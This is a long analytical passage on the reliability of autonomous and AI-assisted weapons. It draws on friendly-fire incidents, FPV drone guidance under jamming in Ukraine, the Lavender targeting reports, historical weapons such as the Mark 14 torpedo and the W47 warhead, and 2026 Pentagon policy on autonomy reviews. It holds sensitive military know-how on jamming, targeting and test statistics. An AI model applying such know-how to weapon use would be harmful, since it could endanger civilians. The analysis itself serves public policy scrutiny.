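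The ship's IFF had been faulty for weeks, as had Link 16, the network that ships and aircraft use to share their positions. On the night of the shootdown, Link 16 failed for about three hours. It was running again more than two hours before the launch, but the crew wrongly believed that both systems were working properly and that all friendly aircraft had landed. Operators labeled the two jets "unknown," and someone identified one as an anti-ship missile. A voice on the radio said "stop shooting at us," but for almost five minutes the officer on watch gave no order to hold fire. The Navy removed the ship's captain the following month.

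A bad connection misled people who made the decisions themselves, as it had in Kuwait 21 years earlier. Replacing them with an autonomous weapon would not remove the error if the weapon got its picture of the airspace from the same faulty network, and the weapon might act on the error sooner.

The most serious friendly-fire case of 2026 may not have involved an automatic weapon. On March 2, local time, three US F-15E fighters went down over Kuwait during Iranian air, missile and drone attacks. All six crew members survived. U.S. Central Command's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) attributes the losses to "Kuwaiti air defenses." Early rumors blamed a ground-based system such as Patriot, but unauthenticated videos analyzed in The War Zone's *Kuwaiti F/A-18's Triple Friendly Fire Shootdown Gets Stranger By The Day* (2026) appear to show a Kuwaiti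 F/A-18 hitting an F-15E at close range, probably with a heat-seeking missile. Unnamed sources gave a similar account in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s*.

Central Command said in March that it was investigating. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury* (2026), updated on October 5, lists the three jets as friendly-fire losses but gives no cause. If one pilot did shoot down all three, that would count against Scharre's argument that a person who approves each shot can stop a mistake from repeating. A former F/A-18 pilot told The War Zone that he could imagine one accidental launch but not three.

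### Jamming and terminal guidance in Ukraine

In Ukraine, the unreliable part of a drone is often its radio link to the pilot. Most small attack drones there are first-person-view (FPV) drones, whose pilots wear goggles showing the view from the drone's camera. The pilot's signal weakens with the square of the distance. If the pilot is 10 kilometers from the drone and an equally powerful jammer is 100 meters from it, the jammer's signal is 10,000 times as strong at the drone. Pilots can switch frequencies, and better receivers resist some jamming. But soldiers put jammers on the vehicles they want to protect, so interference is worst in the last seconds, when steering matters most. Hills and buildings can also block the signal as the drone descends.

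Terminal guidance steers an FPV drone in the last seconds of flight, after the link to the pilot drops, by following the patch of the image that the pilot marked while the link still worked. The software may lose a vehicle that drives behind trees, or drift onto something with a similar shape. An ordinary FPV drone that loses its link will probably miss, so the software does not have to be very good to improve the odds of a hit.

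Kateryna Bondar, an analyst who studied Ukraine's drone industry for CSIS, gave the best-known estimate in March 2025. She wrote that autonomous navigation raises the share of successful attacks from 10 to 20 percent to 70 to 80 percent, and cuts the number of drones needed per target from eight or nine to one or two. Two other counts help put the 10 to 20 percent success rate in context. Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of RUSI, a British defense think tank, drew on fieldwork in Ukraine, and Jakub Jajcay, a former Slovak soldier who served in a Ukrainian drone unit, published figures for his own team.

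| Source | What was counted | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Watling and Reynolds, 2025 | Ukrainian FPV drones that reached their targets | 20–40% |
| Jajcay, 2025 | Sorties flown by his team that hit the intended target | 43% |
| Jajcay, 2025 | The same, with canceled missions included | 20–30% |
| Bondar, 2025 | Attacks without autonomous navigation | 10–20% |
| Bondar, 2025 | Attacks with autonomous navigation | 70–80% |

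Jajcay's team had a hit rate of 43 percent, or about 25 percent if the count includes missions that it called off because of weather, jamming or broken equipment. A maker could therefore claim a large improvement by comparing one product's rate per attack with another's rate per mission, even if both performed equally well. Hits also differ in value, and Jajcay wrote that many of his team's hits were on targets that another weapon had already struck.

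None of these figures comes from a trial in which the same crews flew both kinds of drone against the same targets. If the best units received the new software first, their skill may explain part of the improvement. But the gap in Bondar's figures is so large that guidance probably accounts for some of it. Even if guidance only doubled a success rate of 20 percent, a unit would need half as many drones for each hit.

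Terminal guidance is the strongest combat evidence that an imperfect system can spread quickly. It is also evidence that reliability matters to soldiers, who adopt it because the alternative fails more often. It would meet Horowitz's standard that a new weapon should be at least as good as those already in use. That standard is easy to meet when jamming has made the existing weapon so poor, and most of the failures it adds are drones that crash in a field.

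Russia and Ukraine also get around jamming without autonomy, by flying drones that trail a thin fiber-optic cable. The cable carries the pilot's commands and the video, so a person keeps control until impact, but it adds weight, limits the range and can snag. Russia used these drones widely first, and Ukraine copied them. Competition pushed both sides toward whatever worked under jamming, which in this case was a weapon controlled by a person.

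### The most autonomous weapons in the Ukraine war

Some developers claim much more than terminal guidance. In 2023 the Ukrainian company Saker said that its Scout drone could recognize 64 types of Russian military equipment and had attacked some by itself on a small scale. If Saker's claim is true, the Scout is an autonomous weapon. The Wall Street Journal reported in September 2025 that Ukrainian troops had used software from another company, Swarmer, more than 100 times, usually with one scouting drone and two bombers. People chose the target and authorized the attack, and the drones coordinated with one another to determine which would strike and when.

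The boldest claim about a Russian weapon concerns the V2U, an attack drone that Ukraine's military intelligence agency described in June 2025. According to the agency, the drone uses an American-designed processor, can search for and select targets by itself, and can navigate by comparing its camera's view with stored pictures of the ground. The claim about hardware is fairly credible because Ukraine could recover wrecked drones and examine their parts. But the hardware does not show how often the drone attacked a target that no person had chosen, or how often it chose correctly. An intelligence agency at war also has reasons to publicize an enemy's dangerous new weapon.

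Both sides face several of the same limits. Russia and Ukraine use many of the same Soviet-designed vehicles, so recognizing a tank does not reveal whose it is. Small drones carry cheap cameras that see poorly in fog and darkness, and both armies use nets, decoys and camouflage. A commander can reduce the danger by sending autonomous drones only into areas where no friendly troops or civilians remain. The older air defenses also depend on a cleared area, but a town near the front is much harder to clear than the sea around a ship.

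### Western drones that failed in tests and at the front

Soldiers may give up on an unreliable drone before the governments that pay for it do. The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2025 that Anduril's Altius drones had crashed and missed their targets in Ukraine. The soldiers in Ukraine's security service who flew them found the problems so serious that they stopped using the drones in 2024. Anduril replied in general terms that it tests constantly and fails often, and that failure is a normal part of developing weapons quickly.

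Other buyers did not withdraw. In March 2025 Britain announced a contract worth nearly £30 million to supply Ukraine with more Altius drones. The US government had approved the sale of up to 291 to Taiwan in 2024, and deliveries began in 2025. These purchases don't prove that the buyers ignored the failures, since Anduril may have fixed some of them and a drone that fails under Russian jamming may do better elsewhere. But Taiwan plans to use such weapons in conditions at least as difficult as Ukraine's. The soldiers' reaction resembles that of the special operations troops in Somalia who disconnected Project Maven's software. It supports Horowitz's argument best where users can refuse a weapon and have an alternative.

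The US Navy had similar trouble with uncrewed boats. Reuters reported in August 2025 that during a test off California, one boat stalled and another ran into it and vaulted over its deck. In an earlier incident, a boat under tow suddenly accelerated and capsized the boat towing it, throwing the towing boat's captain into the water. Reuters attributed the accidents to software failures and human error, including poor communication between the boats' own systems and autonomy software from other companies. The boats were part of a wider push for cheap uncrewed weapons that included the Pentagon's Replicator program.

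The Pentagon paused a contract worth close to $20 million with L3Harris, one of the companies that supplied the autonomy software. Unreliability delayed one supplier's software but did not end the larger program, for which the Navy had already bought large numbers of boats. Because these accidents happened in tests, testing worked as intended if the Navy fixed the faults before it sent the boats into combat.

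### The disputed attack in Libya

People often cite Libya as the site of the first autonomous drone attack on humans. The claim comes from a March 2021 report by a United Nations panel of experts about the arms embargo on Libya. The panel wrote that drones and other weapons, including the Kargu-2, a small Turkish quadcopter that carries an explosive charge, pursued forces loyal to the commander Khalifa Haftar as they retreated in 2020. It said such systems could attack "without requiring data connectivity between the operator and the munition."

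That sentence describes a capability that the weapon's owners had programmed into it. The report does not say that a particular Kargu-2 chose and killed a person, or explain how the panel knew which mode the drones were in. STM, the Turkish manufacturer, had advertised the drone's ability to recognize targets with machine learning. After the report drew attention, STM's chief executive said that the Kargu-2 could not select and attack a target unless an operator pressed a button.

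Both sides could be partly right. If an operator pressed the button once and the drone then lost contact and searched by itself, it could still count as an autonomous weapon under the Pentagon's definition. Without the drone's software logs or the operator's testimony, investigators cannot tell from the debris whether this happened. The case shows that a government had such a weapon and may have used it autonomously, but it provides no evidence of the weapon's accuracy.

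### Lavender and a reported error rate

Militaries may accept more errors from software that only recommends targets, because a person formally makes the decision. In April 2024 the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine and Local Call on an Israeli system called Lavender. Six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers told him that Lavender used machine learning to rate how likely each person in Gaza was to belong to an armed group, and that early in the war it had marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants.

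According to the report, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred names and found that the system was correct about 90 percent of the time. The army then allowed officers to rely on its lists. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that the person was a man. If the 10 percent error rate held for all 37,000 people the system marked, it wrongly marked about 3,700, some with only loose ties to an armed group and others with none. The army did not attack everyone on the list, so this figure is not a count of people killed by mistake. It also leaves out relatives and neighbors who died in attacks on correctly identified militants.

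The sample was a reasonable size, since a result of 90 percent from 300 names would fit a true rate between about 86 and 93 percent. But a sample taken at the start of a war may not reflect the system's accuracy months later, when people have moved, changed phones or passed them on to relatives. The result also depends on how the checkers decided who counted as a militant.

The Israeli military denied the central claim, saying that it does not use an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone is one. It described the system as a database that helps analysts compare intelligence sources, not a list of people it may attack. It also said that analysts must examine each target independently and check that an attack would comply with international law and military rules.

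The two accounts agree that a system existed but differ on how officers used its output. A written rule that analysts must check every target does not rule out 20-second approvals, and six unnamed officers may not have seen how every unit worked. If the officers' account is right, the military knew the error rate and judged it acceptable, so unreliability did not prevent use. Horowitz's argument from self-interest is weakest here, because almost all of the harm from errors would have fallen on Palestinians rather than on the officers who approved the lists.

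### What combat records leave out

Official inquiries are the best evidence about failures, but militaries seldom publish them in full. The Defense Science Board's complete Patriot report is classified, and the Navy blacked out many conclusions in its *Gettysburg* investigation, including those on accountability. Inquiries also tend to follow the deaths of a country's own or allied troops. Nobody would have examined the Tornado's IFF so closely if the Patriot battery had destroyed an Iraqi aircraft with the same fault.

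Much of the information about these failures is never recorded, so secrecy is only part of the problem. The Defense Science Board noted that even the Patriot cases often had too little data to establish exact causes. An attack drone usually destroys its computer when it explodes. If it hits a tank, a video won't show whether the pilot or the software steered the last 200 meters. If it crashes in a forest, its owner may not know whether the cause was jamming, a flat battery or a mistaken target.

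Reporting also favors success. Ukraine awards drone units points for hits proven on video, which they can exchange for equipment. The scheme gives units a good reason to document hits but not misses. A thousand videos of successful attacks could come from 2,000 launches, a success rate of 50 percent, or from 10,000, a rate of 10 percent.

Even careful counts of losses may not show how many were caused by malfunctions, which an engineer needs to know. The Congressional Research Service cites a report that the United States lost at least 45 MQ-9 Reaper drones in its operations against Iran, which began in February 2026, but it does not separate losses to enemy fire from malfunctions. It warns that its totals may change because of classification, continued fighting and uncertainty about causes. Reapers are large, expensive aircraft flown by human pilots on the ground. For small drones that armies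 use up by the thousand, there is no public count of failed uses.

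## Historical cases: weapons fielded before they worked

Governments have released far more about old weapons than about current ones, including who knew of a fault and what they did about it. None of the older weapons used machine learning, but the people in charge of them faced the same choice between using a weapon that might not work and waiting for a better one.

### The Mark 14 torpedo

The US Navy entered the Second World War with a submarine torpedo, the Mark 14, that it had never used in combat. Its most secret part was a magnetic exploder, which sensed a ship's effect on the earth's magnetic field and was supposed to set off the warhead under the keel, where the hull had no armor. A second mechanism was supposed to set off the warhead on contact. The chapter *Torpedoes* in the Navy's official history of its Bureau of Ordnance, which developed the weapon, explains how one fault hid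 another.

| Fault | Why peacetime tests missed it | What the Navy did |
|---|---|---|
| Ran about 10 feet too deep | The depth recorder made the same error as the depth control | Told crews to allow for it, August 1942 |
| Magnetic exploder went off early | Most tests took place at one magnetic latitude | Switched it off in most of the Pacific, mid-1943 |
| Contact exploder jammed on direct hits | Engineers had strengthened a spring, but later torpedoes were faster | Fitted a lighter firing pin, September 1943 |

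The depth control and the recorder used to check it both measured water pressure at misleading points on the torpedo, so their readings agreed but were wrong. Engineers at the Navy's torpedo station in Newport sometimes fired torpedoes through nets as a separate check, but when the results differed, they trusted the recorder. They also tested with buoyant practice heads, which were too light to match the real warheads as those grew heavier. In fleet exercises, crews set torpedoes to pass under the target to avoid damaging it, and nobody asked how far under they went. In 1938 a destroyer command off California found that half its torpedoes had malfunctioned, and many came up covered in mud from 90 feet down. The bureau's investigator gave more weight to signs of poor maintenance.

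The magnetic exploder was tested even less. By the official account, a torpedo sank an old submarine with the first live shot in May 1926, and the Navy never repeated such a test before the war. Naval Submarine League's *A New Perspective* describes two live shots, one of which passed under the hull without exploding. One success in two tries is consistent with almost any reliability from 1 to 99 percent. Invention & Technology's *Hit Or Miss* puts the price of a torpedo at more than $10,000 at the start of the war. At that price, the 299 trials needed to support a claim of 99 percent reliability would have cost about $3 million.

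Some people in the bureau had been warned. In 1939 a physicist found four causes of early explosions and reported that Newport's engineers were not testing the exploder properly. Once the war began, submarine captains complained that well-aimed torpedoes were missing their targets. The Council of American Ambassadors' *The Great Torpedo Scandal* recounts that an admiral in Australia ran depth tests, and that when the bureau objected to his practice heads, he modified them and got the same result. The bureau accepted the depth error only after Admiral Ernest King, commander of the US Fleet, intervened.

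Submariners and the bureau then disagreed about how often the magnetic exploder set off torpedoes early. Submariners believed it happened with about 10 percent of their torpedoes, while the bureau estimated at most 2 percent. An early explosion could look like a hit through a periscope. Nearly all the captains who suspected the exploder asked to switch it off, but their superiors refused. According to Naval History and Heritage Command's *Torpedo Versus Torpedo*, some switched it off anyway and exaggerated the size of their targets to explain why they had used so many torpedoes. That made their reports less useful to engineers trying to find the fault. Decoded Japanese messages about early explosions helped settle the dispute, and Admiral Chester Nimitz ordered the exploder switched off on June 24, 1943. The official history dates the order a month later.

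This exposed the third fault, which was in the contact exploder. In July 1943 the submarine *Tinosa* fired 15 torpedoes at a huge Japanese tanker. Its crew claimed 12 hits, but only the first two salvos produced explosions. Until then the Pacific submarine command had reported a reassuring nine contact failures among more than 1,800 torpedoes, or 0.5 percent, but most of those torpedoes had missed and so had not tested the exploder. When submariners fired torpedoes into a cliff and dropped dummy warheads onto steel plates, they found that a square hit could jam the firing pin.

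The official history blames thrift, misplaced confidence and secrecy for the Navy's decision to field the Mark 14 torpedo untested. A race with Japan does not explain it. The Bureau of Ordnance did fear its rivals, but this led it to hide the torpedo's magnetic exploder from its own fleet until 1941, so the people most likely to notice the exploder's faults had no chance to. Britain, Germany and Italy already had magnetic exploders. Horowitz argues that militaries want weapons that work, which was true of the submarine crews, but they had little say over the design.

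The Navy's decision to keep the Mark 14 in service is easier to defend than its delay in testing it. Torpedoes were scarce, and withdrawing the Mark 14 would have left submarines with little to fire. By the official account, it was also getting better results than British or German torpedoes even before the Navy corrected its depth fault. The mistake was to spend so long disputing the crews' evidence when a few simple tests could have settled the question.

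The failures also delayed the use of better equipment. Improved magnetic exploders were available by the fall of 1943, but crews distrusted them, and after April 1944 nobody in the Pacific used them. NavWeaps, a reference site on naval weapons, reports that some distrust lasted for 30 years after the war. Soldiers who are given an unreliable drone could likewise distrust a much better one later.

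### The W47 warhead

American submarines began to patrol with Polaris nuclear missiles in November 1960. Competition clearly influenced the schedule, because the Navy had brought the program forward by several years after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957. The Livermore laboratory in California designed the missile's warhead, the W47, but could not make it "one-point safe," meaning that accidentally setting off its explosive at a single point would cause no nuclear blast. A moratorium on nuclear tests from 1958 to 1961 prevented the designers from proving a safer design, so they added a mechanical safety device that had to finish an arming movement before the warhead could work.

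The W47 warhead had a device to prevent an accidental explosion, but the device corroded, and in many of the warheads that inspectors sampled it failed to move all the way. Miller, Brown and Alonso (1987), in *Report to Congress on Stockpile Reliability*, wrote that "a large fraction" of W47s would have been duds because of this and that the number was rising with age. Livermore had to replace the whole fission trigger and confirm the new one in a nuclear test.

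Later accounts often say that 75 percent of W47 warheads were duds, but this unclassified report gives no percentage. Even at that rate, a submarine with 16 missiles would on average have had four that worked, enough to destroy several cities. A threat of nuclear punishment can still deter when most warheads fail, because each one that works does so much harm. A drone swarm meant to stop an invasion needs hundreds of its drones to work, so the W47 is weak evidence that an unreliable swarm would deter anyone.

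The lack of a Soviet attack is even weaker evidence. The United States also had bombers and land-based missiles, and there is no public evidence that Soviet leaders knew about the corrosion or were planning an attack that a working Polaris prevented.

Other warheads besides the W47 had problems. About a third of all American designs that entered service after 1958 needed further nuclear tests to deal with them, although experts had considered each design adequately tested. Miller and colleagues also describe an old B43 bomb that gave half its expected yield in a test because some of its materials had aged radioactively, a problem that affected six other designs. Using several types of weapon therefore gave less protection against a shared fault than the number of types would suggest.

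Warheads usually got fewer than ten nuclear tests each, from development to retirement. Ten straight successes would support a claim of only about 74 percent reliability at 95 percent confidence. The National Academies also concluded that the tests were too few to provide a statistical basis for confidence. Laboratories relied on expert judgment instead, and Miller and colleagues argued that experts would lose that judgment without continued testing. Their own laboratory conducted such tests, so they had an interest in the answer. Ray Kidder, a Livermore physicist whom members of Congress had asked for a separate study, disagreed. In *Maintaining the US stockpile of nuclear weapons*, he found that the old problems had little if any relevance to the warheads of 1987 and that high confidence in those warheads was justified.

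### Missile defense, fielded in order to improve it

The Ground-based Midcourse Defense system is supposed to protect the United States from a few long-range missiles, chiefly North Korean ones. Each interceptor releases a "kill vehicle" that destroys a warhead in space by colliding with it. In December 2002, President George W. Bush announced plans to field the system in 2004. It had hit its target in five of eight tests, and the most recent had failed less than a week before the announcement. Those tests used a substitute booster rocket and a target that carried a tracking beacon.

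Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld argued that a modest missile defense was better than none and that the military would learn by installing equipment and working with it. Officials also wanted a site in Alaska for more realistic tests. The first interceptor went into its silo there in July 2004, and the Pentagon began to treat the system as available in an emergency. In the next two intercept tests, in December 2004 and February 2005, the interceptor failed to launch.

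| Period | Hits | Attempts |
|---|---|---|
| October 1999 to December 2002 | 5 | 8 |
| December 2004 to December 2023 | 7 | 12 |

The second row excludes a 2007 test in which the target missile failed. Twelve hits in 20 attempts are consistent with a true hit rate of 36 to 81 percent. The record may understate progress, because later targets were harder and the four most recent attempts all succeeded, but four successes alone would only support a claim that the rate is at least 47 percent. None of these figures measures the hit rate in combat, where an enemy would choose the time and might use decoys.

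Commanders can fire several interceptors at each missile. If each has a 60 percent chance of hitting and their failures are independent, the chance that four all miss is less than 3 percent. But interceptors that share a design may fail for the same reason. In a December 2010 test, vibration disrupted the guidance unit of a newer kill vehicle, and other interceptors already in their silos had the same design. Government auditors criticized the Pentagon for buying them before testing them. After two failures that year, the cost of showing that the newer type worked rose from $236 million to more than $1 billion.

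This is the clearest historical case of officials knowingly fielding an unproven weapon because of a threat. The decision was fairly reasonable under the earlier decision rule, since an interceptor that misses a nuclear missile usually leaves the country no worse off than having no interceptor. Rumsfeld's argument would be much weaker for a drone that might attack a bus. The argument also works only if leaders remember how weak the defense is. A president who thought the defense was nearly perfect might take risks in a crisis that a better-informed one would avoid.

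### Perimeter and the false alarm of 1983

The Soviet Union put the Perimeter system into service in the mid-1980s because its leaders feared that an American strike might kill them before they could order retaliation. According to most of the accounts Horowitz reviews, if the system detected a nuclear attack, it would contact the General Staff and wait for a reply. If none came, it would pass launch authority to local commanders and fire rockets that transmitted the order to launch.

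People who knew Perimeter disagree about how much of it was automatic. Valery Yarynich, a Soviet colonel who worked on nuclear command, described a crew in a deep bunker who would make the final decision, and only if the leadership had switched the system on beforehand. On his account, Perimeter delegated authority to people when communications failed. Other former Soviet officials described a version that needed no human decision, and some said their superiors had rejected it. Accounts also differ on whether the Soviet Union ever fully deployed Perimeter. None of them describes a machine choosing new targets, so Perimeter is a poor precedent for a drone that searches for its own targets.

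In September 1983, the Soviet satellite warning system Oko reported that the United States had launched one missile and then four more. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the officer on watch, reported the alert as a malfunction because he knew the system was new and imperfect and reasoned that a real first strike would involve far more than five missiles. Sunlight reflecting off high clouds had caused the false alarm.

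Horowitz thinks nuclear war could easily have followed if Petrov had trusted the machine. That may overstate the danger, because his superiors would probably have looked for confirmation from ground radar before acting. But they would have had only minutes to do so, and tensions were very high after Soviet fighters had shot down a Korean airliner three weeks earlier.

By most descriptions, Perimeter looked for signs of actual nuclear explosions, which reflected sunlight could not imitate, so Oko's error would not have triggered it. Perimeter may have made a war by false alarm less likely, since leaders who believed that retaliation was certain could wait before acting on a warning. But that benefit depended on Perimeter not activating when there had been no attack, and nobody could test the system against a real nuclear war. The Soviet Union also kept Perimeter secret, so it mainly reassured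 Soviet leaders and could hardly have deterred the United States.

Petrov drew on knowledge that Oko lacked, such as what an American attack would probably look like. Horowitz points out a related problem with learning systems, which engineers would have to train on simulated attacks because there are almost no real ones. He also worries that a government that trusted such a system might employ fewer watch officers, or that those who remained would defer to it.

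### Weapons that governments stopped

These cases cannot show how often militaries field weapons that don't work, because a torpedo that bounces off a tanker is more likely to become famous than a weapon that never leaves the test range. Militaries also held back several weapons that didn't work.

The Sergeant York was an anti-aircraft gun meant to protect US Army tanks from Soviet helicopters and jets. It had two 40-millimeter guns and a radar adapted from a fighter aircraft, all mounted on an old tank chassis. The Army planned to buy 618. The radar had trouble distinguishing low-flying helicopters from the ground behind them, and Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger canceled the program after realistic trials in 1985. By then the government had spent about $1.8 billion on it.

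Competition with the Soviet Union did not save the Army's anti-aircraft gun, even though the Cold War was at one of its tensest points and Soviet helicopters were a real danger to American tanks. Competition also counted against the gun, because newer Soviet helicopters carried missiles that outranged its shells. Weinberger said it was not effective enough against the growing threat to justify its cost. The Army could also fall back on older guns and missiles, an option submariners did not have in 1942. Congress had recently created an independent testing office in the Pentagon, which gave Weinberger evidence that did not come only from the people who wanted to buy the gun.

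Nuclear weapons provide two more examples. Around 1960, engineers realized that they had not tested the B28 bomb's resistance to accidental explosion under the worst conditions. Production slowed drastically, and the Air Force suspended some bomber missions in Europe at a time of high tension. The fault threatened Americans and their allies in peacetime, which may help explain why the military reacted so strongly. The W80 cruise missile warhead was ready to enter service when a nuclear test at low temperature produced only a small fraction of the expected yield. Its designers changed it and tested it again before deployment.

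Missile defense is a mixed case. In 2019 the Pentagon canceled a redesigned kill vehicle because of technical problems, after spending more than $1 billion on it. The older interceptors it was supposed to improve on stayed in service despite their own unreliability. They had supporters, trained crews and no immediate substitute. Militaries seem to find it easier to reject an unreliable new weapon than to retire one already in service.

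### What applies to learning software

A drone trained and tested on images from the same simulator can have a problem much like that of the Mark 14's depth recorder. Any mistake in the simulation affects both training and testing, so the drone still gets a good score. Real flights over unfamiliar ground can check the simulator, as the nets checked the depth recorder at Newport, provided the developers believe the flight results when they disagree with the simulator's. The W80's failure is a similar warning, because the warhead had passed extensive non-nuclear tests, including cold ones.

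Small changes can also have effects that nobody understands. Livermore rebuilt the W68, a later submarine warhead, with several new materials and a more stable explosive that the laboratory had tested years before. The yield was lower than predicted, and in 1987 the designers still could not explain why. Retraining a model poses a worse version of this problem, because it may change millions of internal values at once, and engineers cannot examine them one by one as they could a list of changed parts.

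A lighter firing pin permanently fixed a mechanical fault in the Navy's torpedoes, because steel behaves the same way wherever a torpedo strikes it, but a drone retrained to recognize one kind of camouflage may fail against the next. However, an army can send new software to thousands of drones in a day, while the Navy had to recall torpedoes and strip the zinc plating from their tanks when it clogged the machinery. Faster updates would have saved the submariners many months, but a faulty update could disable a whole force just as quickly.

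In 1943 Admiral William Blandy, the head of the Bureau of Ordnance, ordered that the Navy adopt no torpedo device until it had tested the device under conditions as close as possible to battle. His rule is much easier to follow now, because an army can afford to fire hundreds of cheap drones to count the duds, which nobody could do with nuclear warheads.

The biggest difference between these historical weapons and autonomous ones is the kind of harm their failures cause. The historical weapons mostly failed by doing nothing, which hurt their own side through lost targets, wasted money or a weaker deterrent. Even so, the Navy took 21 months of war to fix a torpedo whose failures endangered its own crews. A military has even less reason to hurry when an autonomous weapon's failures harm foreign civilians.

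## What governments order, fund and negotiate

The Navy's Bureau of Ordnance both developed the Mark 14 torpedo and judged its tests, so it did not have to convince anyone else that the torpedo worked before submarines carried it to war. In 2012, the Pentagon adopted a rule requiring autonomous weapons to be approved by officials outside the program developing them. That rule, along with related budgets and treaty positions, shows what officials are now willing to order, fund and promise.

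### Tests, senior review and the waiver

The current version of the US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09, from January 2023, requires developers to test a weapon in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. The weapon has to finish its attack within the time and area its commander intended, or else stop or get further instructions from its operator. Developers also have to make it robust enough that failures are rare and do limited damage, and test it again after changing its software. The directive sets no maximum failure rate and no minimum number of trials, so the officials who review the results decide whether they are good enough. Fifty trials without a failure, for example, would support a claim of only about 94 percent reliability, at 95 percent confidence.

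Three officials have to approve a new autonomous weapon before formal development begins: the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The weapon needs a second review before the military fields it, with the under secretary for acquisition replacing the one for research and engineering. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, takes part in the first review but can't approve a weapon alone.

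The deputy defense secretary can waive the senior review when the military need is urgent, but the weapon must still pass a legal review. Competition can override the rule most easily through this waiver, because a military that fears a rival will consider many of its needs urgent.

Very little is public about how the Pentagon has used either procedure. In November 2023 a spokeswoman would not tell the Associated Press whether any weapon was then under review. Congress has since required the department to report to it on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons, but outsiders still cannot tell whether the review has stopped bad weapons, approved good ones or rarely been used. If it has rarely been used, militaries may be avoiding autonomy because it is unreliable, or companies may be adding a button for the operator to press so that their weapons count as semi-autonomous and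 skip the review.

### The orders of 2026

On January 9, 2026, the day he ordered the "any lawful use" clause, Hegseth also issued a department-wide AI strategy. He wrote that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh "the risks of imperfect alignment." Alignment is how closely an AI system's behavior matches what people intend, so he was accepting some misbehavior in order to move faster. The strategy called for deploying new commercial models within 30 days of public release. It also listed testing and certification among the obstacles to remove, along with slow contracting and hiring.

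Hegseth's sentence doesn't distinguish between uses of AI, but whether he was right depends on the use. In the earlier decision rule, waiting carried an expected loss of 15. If a failure causes a loss of 40, waiting is the greater risk as long as the weapon fails less than about 38 percent of the time. If a failure causes a loss of 400, as it might for a swarm over a town, that threshold drops to about 4 percent. A planning assistant that writes a clumsy memo does almost no harm, and much of the strategy is about software of that kind.

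In April, the Pentagon revised its doctrine on how American forces choose targets. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg story, describes a new chapter on the future, which anticipates a move from systems in which a person starts each action to systems in which AI starts it and a person monitors. The chapter says the speed of war and "our adversaries' own advances in AI" may require "completely autonomous systems." It also warns that relying on AI alone raises serious moral and legal dilemmas, and it calls for clear ethical guidelines but does not provide them.

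This is among the most direct official evidence that fear of a rival pushes a military toward autonomy. But "may require" is a prediction in a chapter about the future, and it doesn't require changes to any weapon. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself. That can be true even though a Phalanx gun selects and strikes targets by itself, because the Phalanx uses no modern AI.

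In National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, of June 5, President Trump then ordered the Pentagon to update the directive itself within 90 days, by September 3. A week after the memorandum, Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator from Arizona, wrote to Hegseth about the risks. His letter (Senator Gallego's office, 2026) quotes the memorandum's aims of "eliminat[ing] unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" and adapting commercial or open-source AI. Gallego doubted that 90 days allowed enough analysis and asked how the new version would prevent attacks on American troops and on civilians in countries that host them.

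Gallego also pointed out that American forces depend on other countries for bases and for permission to fly over their territory. If an autonomous weapon killed civilians in one of those countries, its government might withdraw that permission. A rival could therefore gain by tricking a hastily fielded weapon into such a mistake. The debate over reliability usually leaves this argument out.

The American military would then have a selfish reason to care about mistakes that kill foreign civilians, because it would lose something it values. Under the decision rule, if losing a base adds 20 to the harm from a failure, the reliability required when a rival may field first rises from 50 to 64 percent. The argument is weaker in enemy territory, where no friendly government can close a base, and weaker still in a major war, when a frightened host may tolerate such mistakes.

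One of Gallego's questions was about targeting recommendations from decision-support software, which the 2023 directive does not cover. That software is already in heavy use. InternetUA's *Росія і США спільно саботують конвенцію щодо військового ШІ* (2026), relaying a Washington Post investigation, reports that American forces used Anthropic's chatbot to identify almost 1,000 targets on the first day of the war with Iran. If the new version still covers only weapons, it will not apply to decision-support software, the military use of AI that has spread fastest.

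The Pentagon had not published an update by late September, more than three weeks after the deadline. Officials may have found the work harder than the White House expected, or they may have finished it and kept it private, as they did with the targeting doctrine. A 2023 law requires the department to notify Congress within 30 days of any change to the directive, so Congress would probably learn of a change before the public. Until the text appears, outsiders cannot tell whether the Pentagon has shortened the tests, widened the waiver or only clarified some definitions.

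### Replicator, the new command and the money

Orders to move faster have often produced less than officials hoped. In August 2023, Deputy Defense Secretary Kathleen Hicks announced Replicator, a program to field several thousand cheap autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months to counter China's larger forces. By the end of the 24 months, in August 2025, the program had delivered hundreds, according to public accounts. The Wall Street Journal reported that some of the chosen systems were unreliable, while others cost too much or took too long to make in quantity. The Pentagon also had trouble finding software that could coordinate drones from different companies.

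Replicator is useful evidence because the program had a stated rival, a deadline and strong support from senior leaders, and it still missed its target. Unreliability was one reason, but the public record does not show how many systems were held back by unreliability and how many by slow production. The two can be hard to separate, because a company that finds a fault late has to redesign the drone, and that delay looks like slow production on a delivery schedule.

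The Trump administration has since requested about $54.6 billion for autonomous warfare in fiscal year 2027, more than 50 times the roughly $1 billion planned for Replicator over two years. What it gets will depend on both Congress and the manufacturers. Even so, a request this large makes it hard to argue that testing cheap drones costs too much. At $5,000 per drone, the 2,995 flights needed to support a claim of 99.9 percent reliability would cost about $15 million, less than 0.03 percent of the request.

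On September 30, 2026, Hegseth announced the Autonomous Warfare Command, which would bring the military's scattered drone programs together under one four-star officer. A team called Project Agincourt, led by Owen West and Max Strasiser, is setting it up. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes the schedule West and Strasiser issued on November 30. They plan to give the services instructions on robotics careers by December 4, discuss legal powers with Congress by December 31, and send the president a nominee for commander by January 7. The command is supposed to reach initial capability by October 1, 2027.

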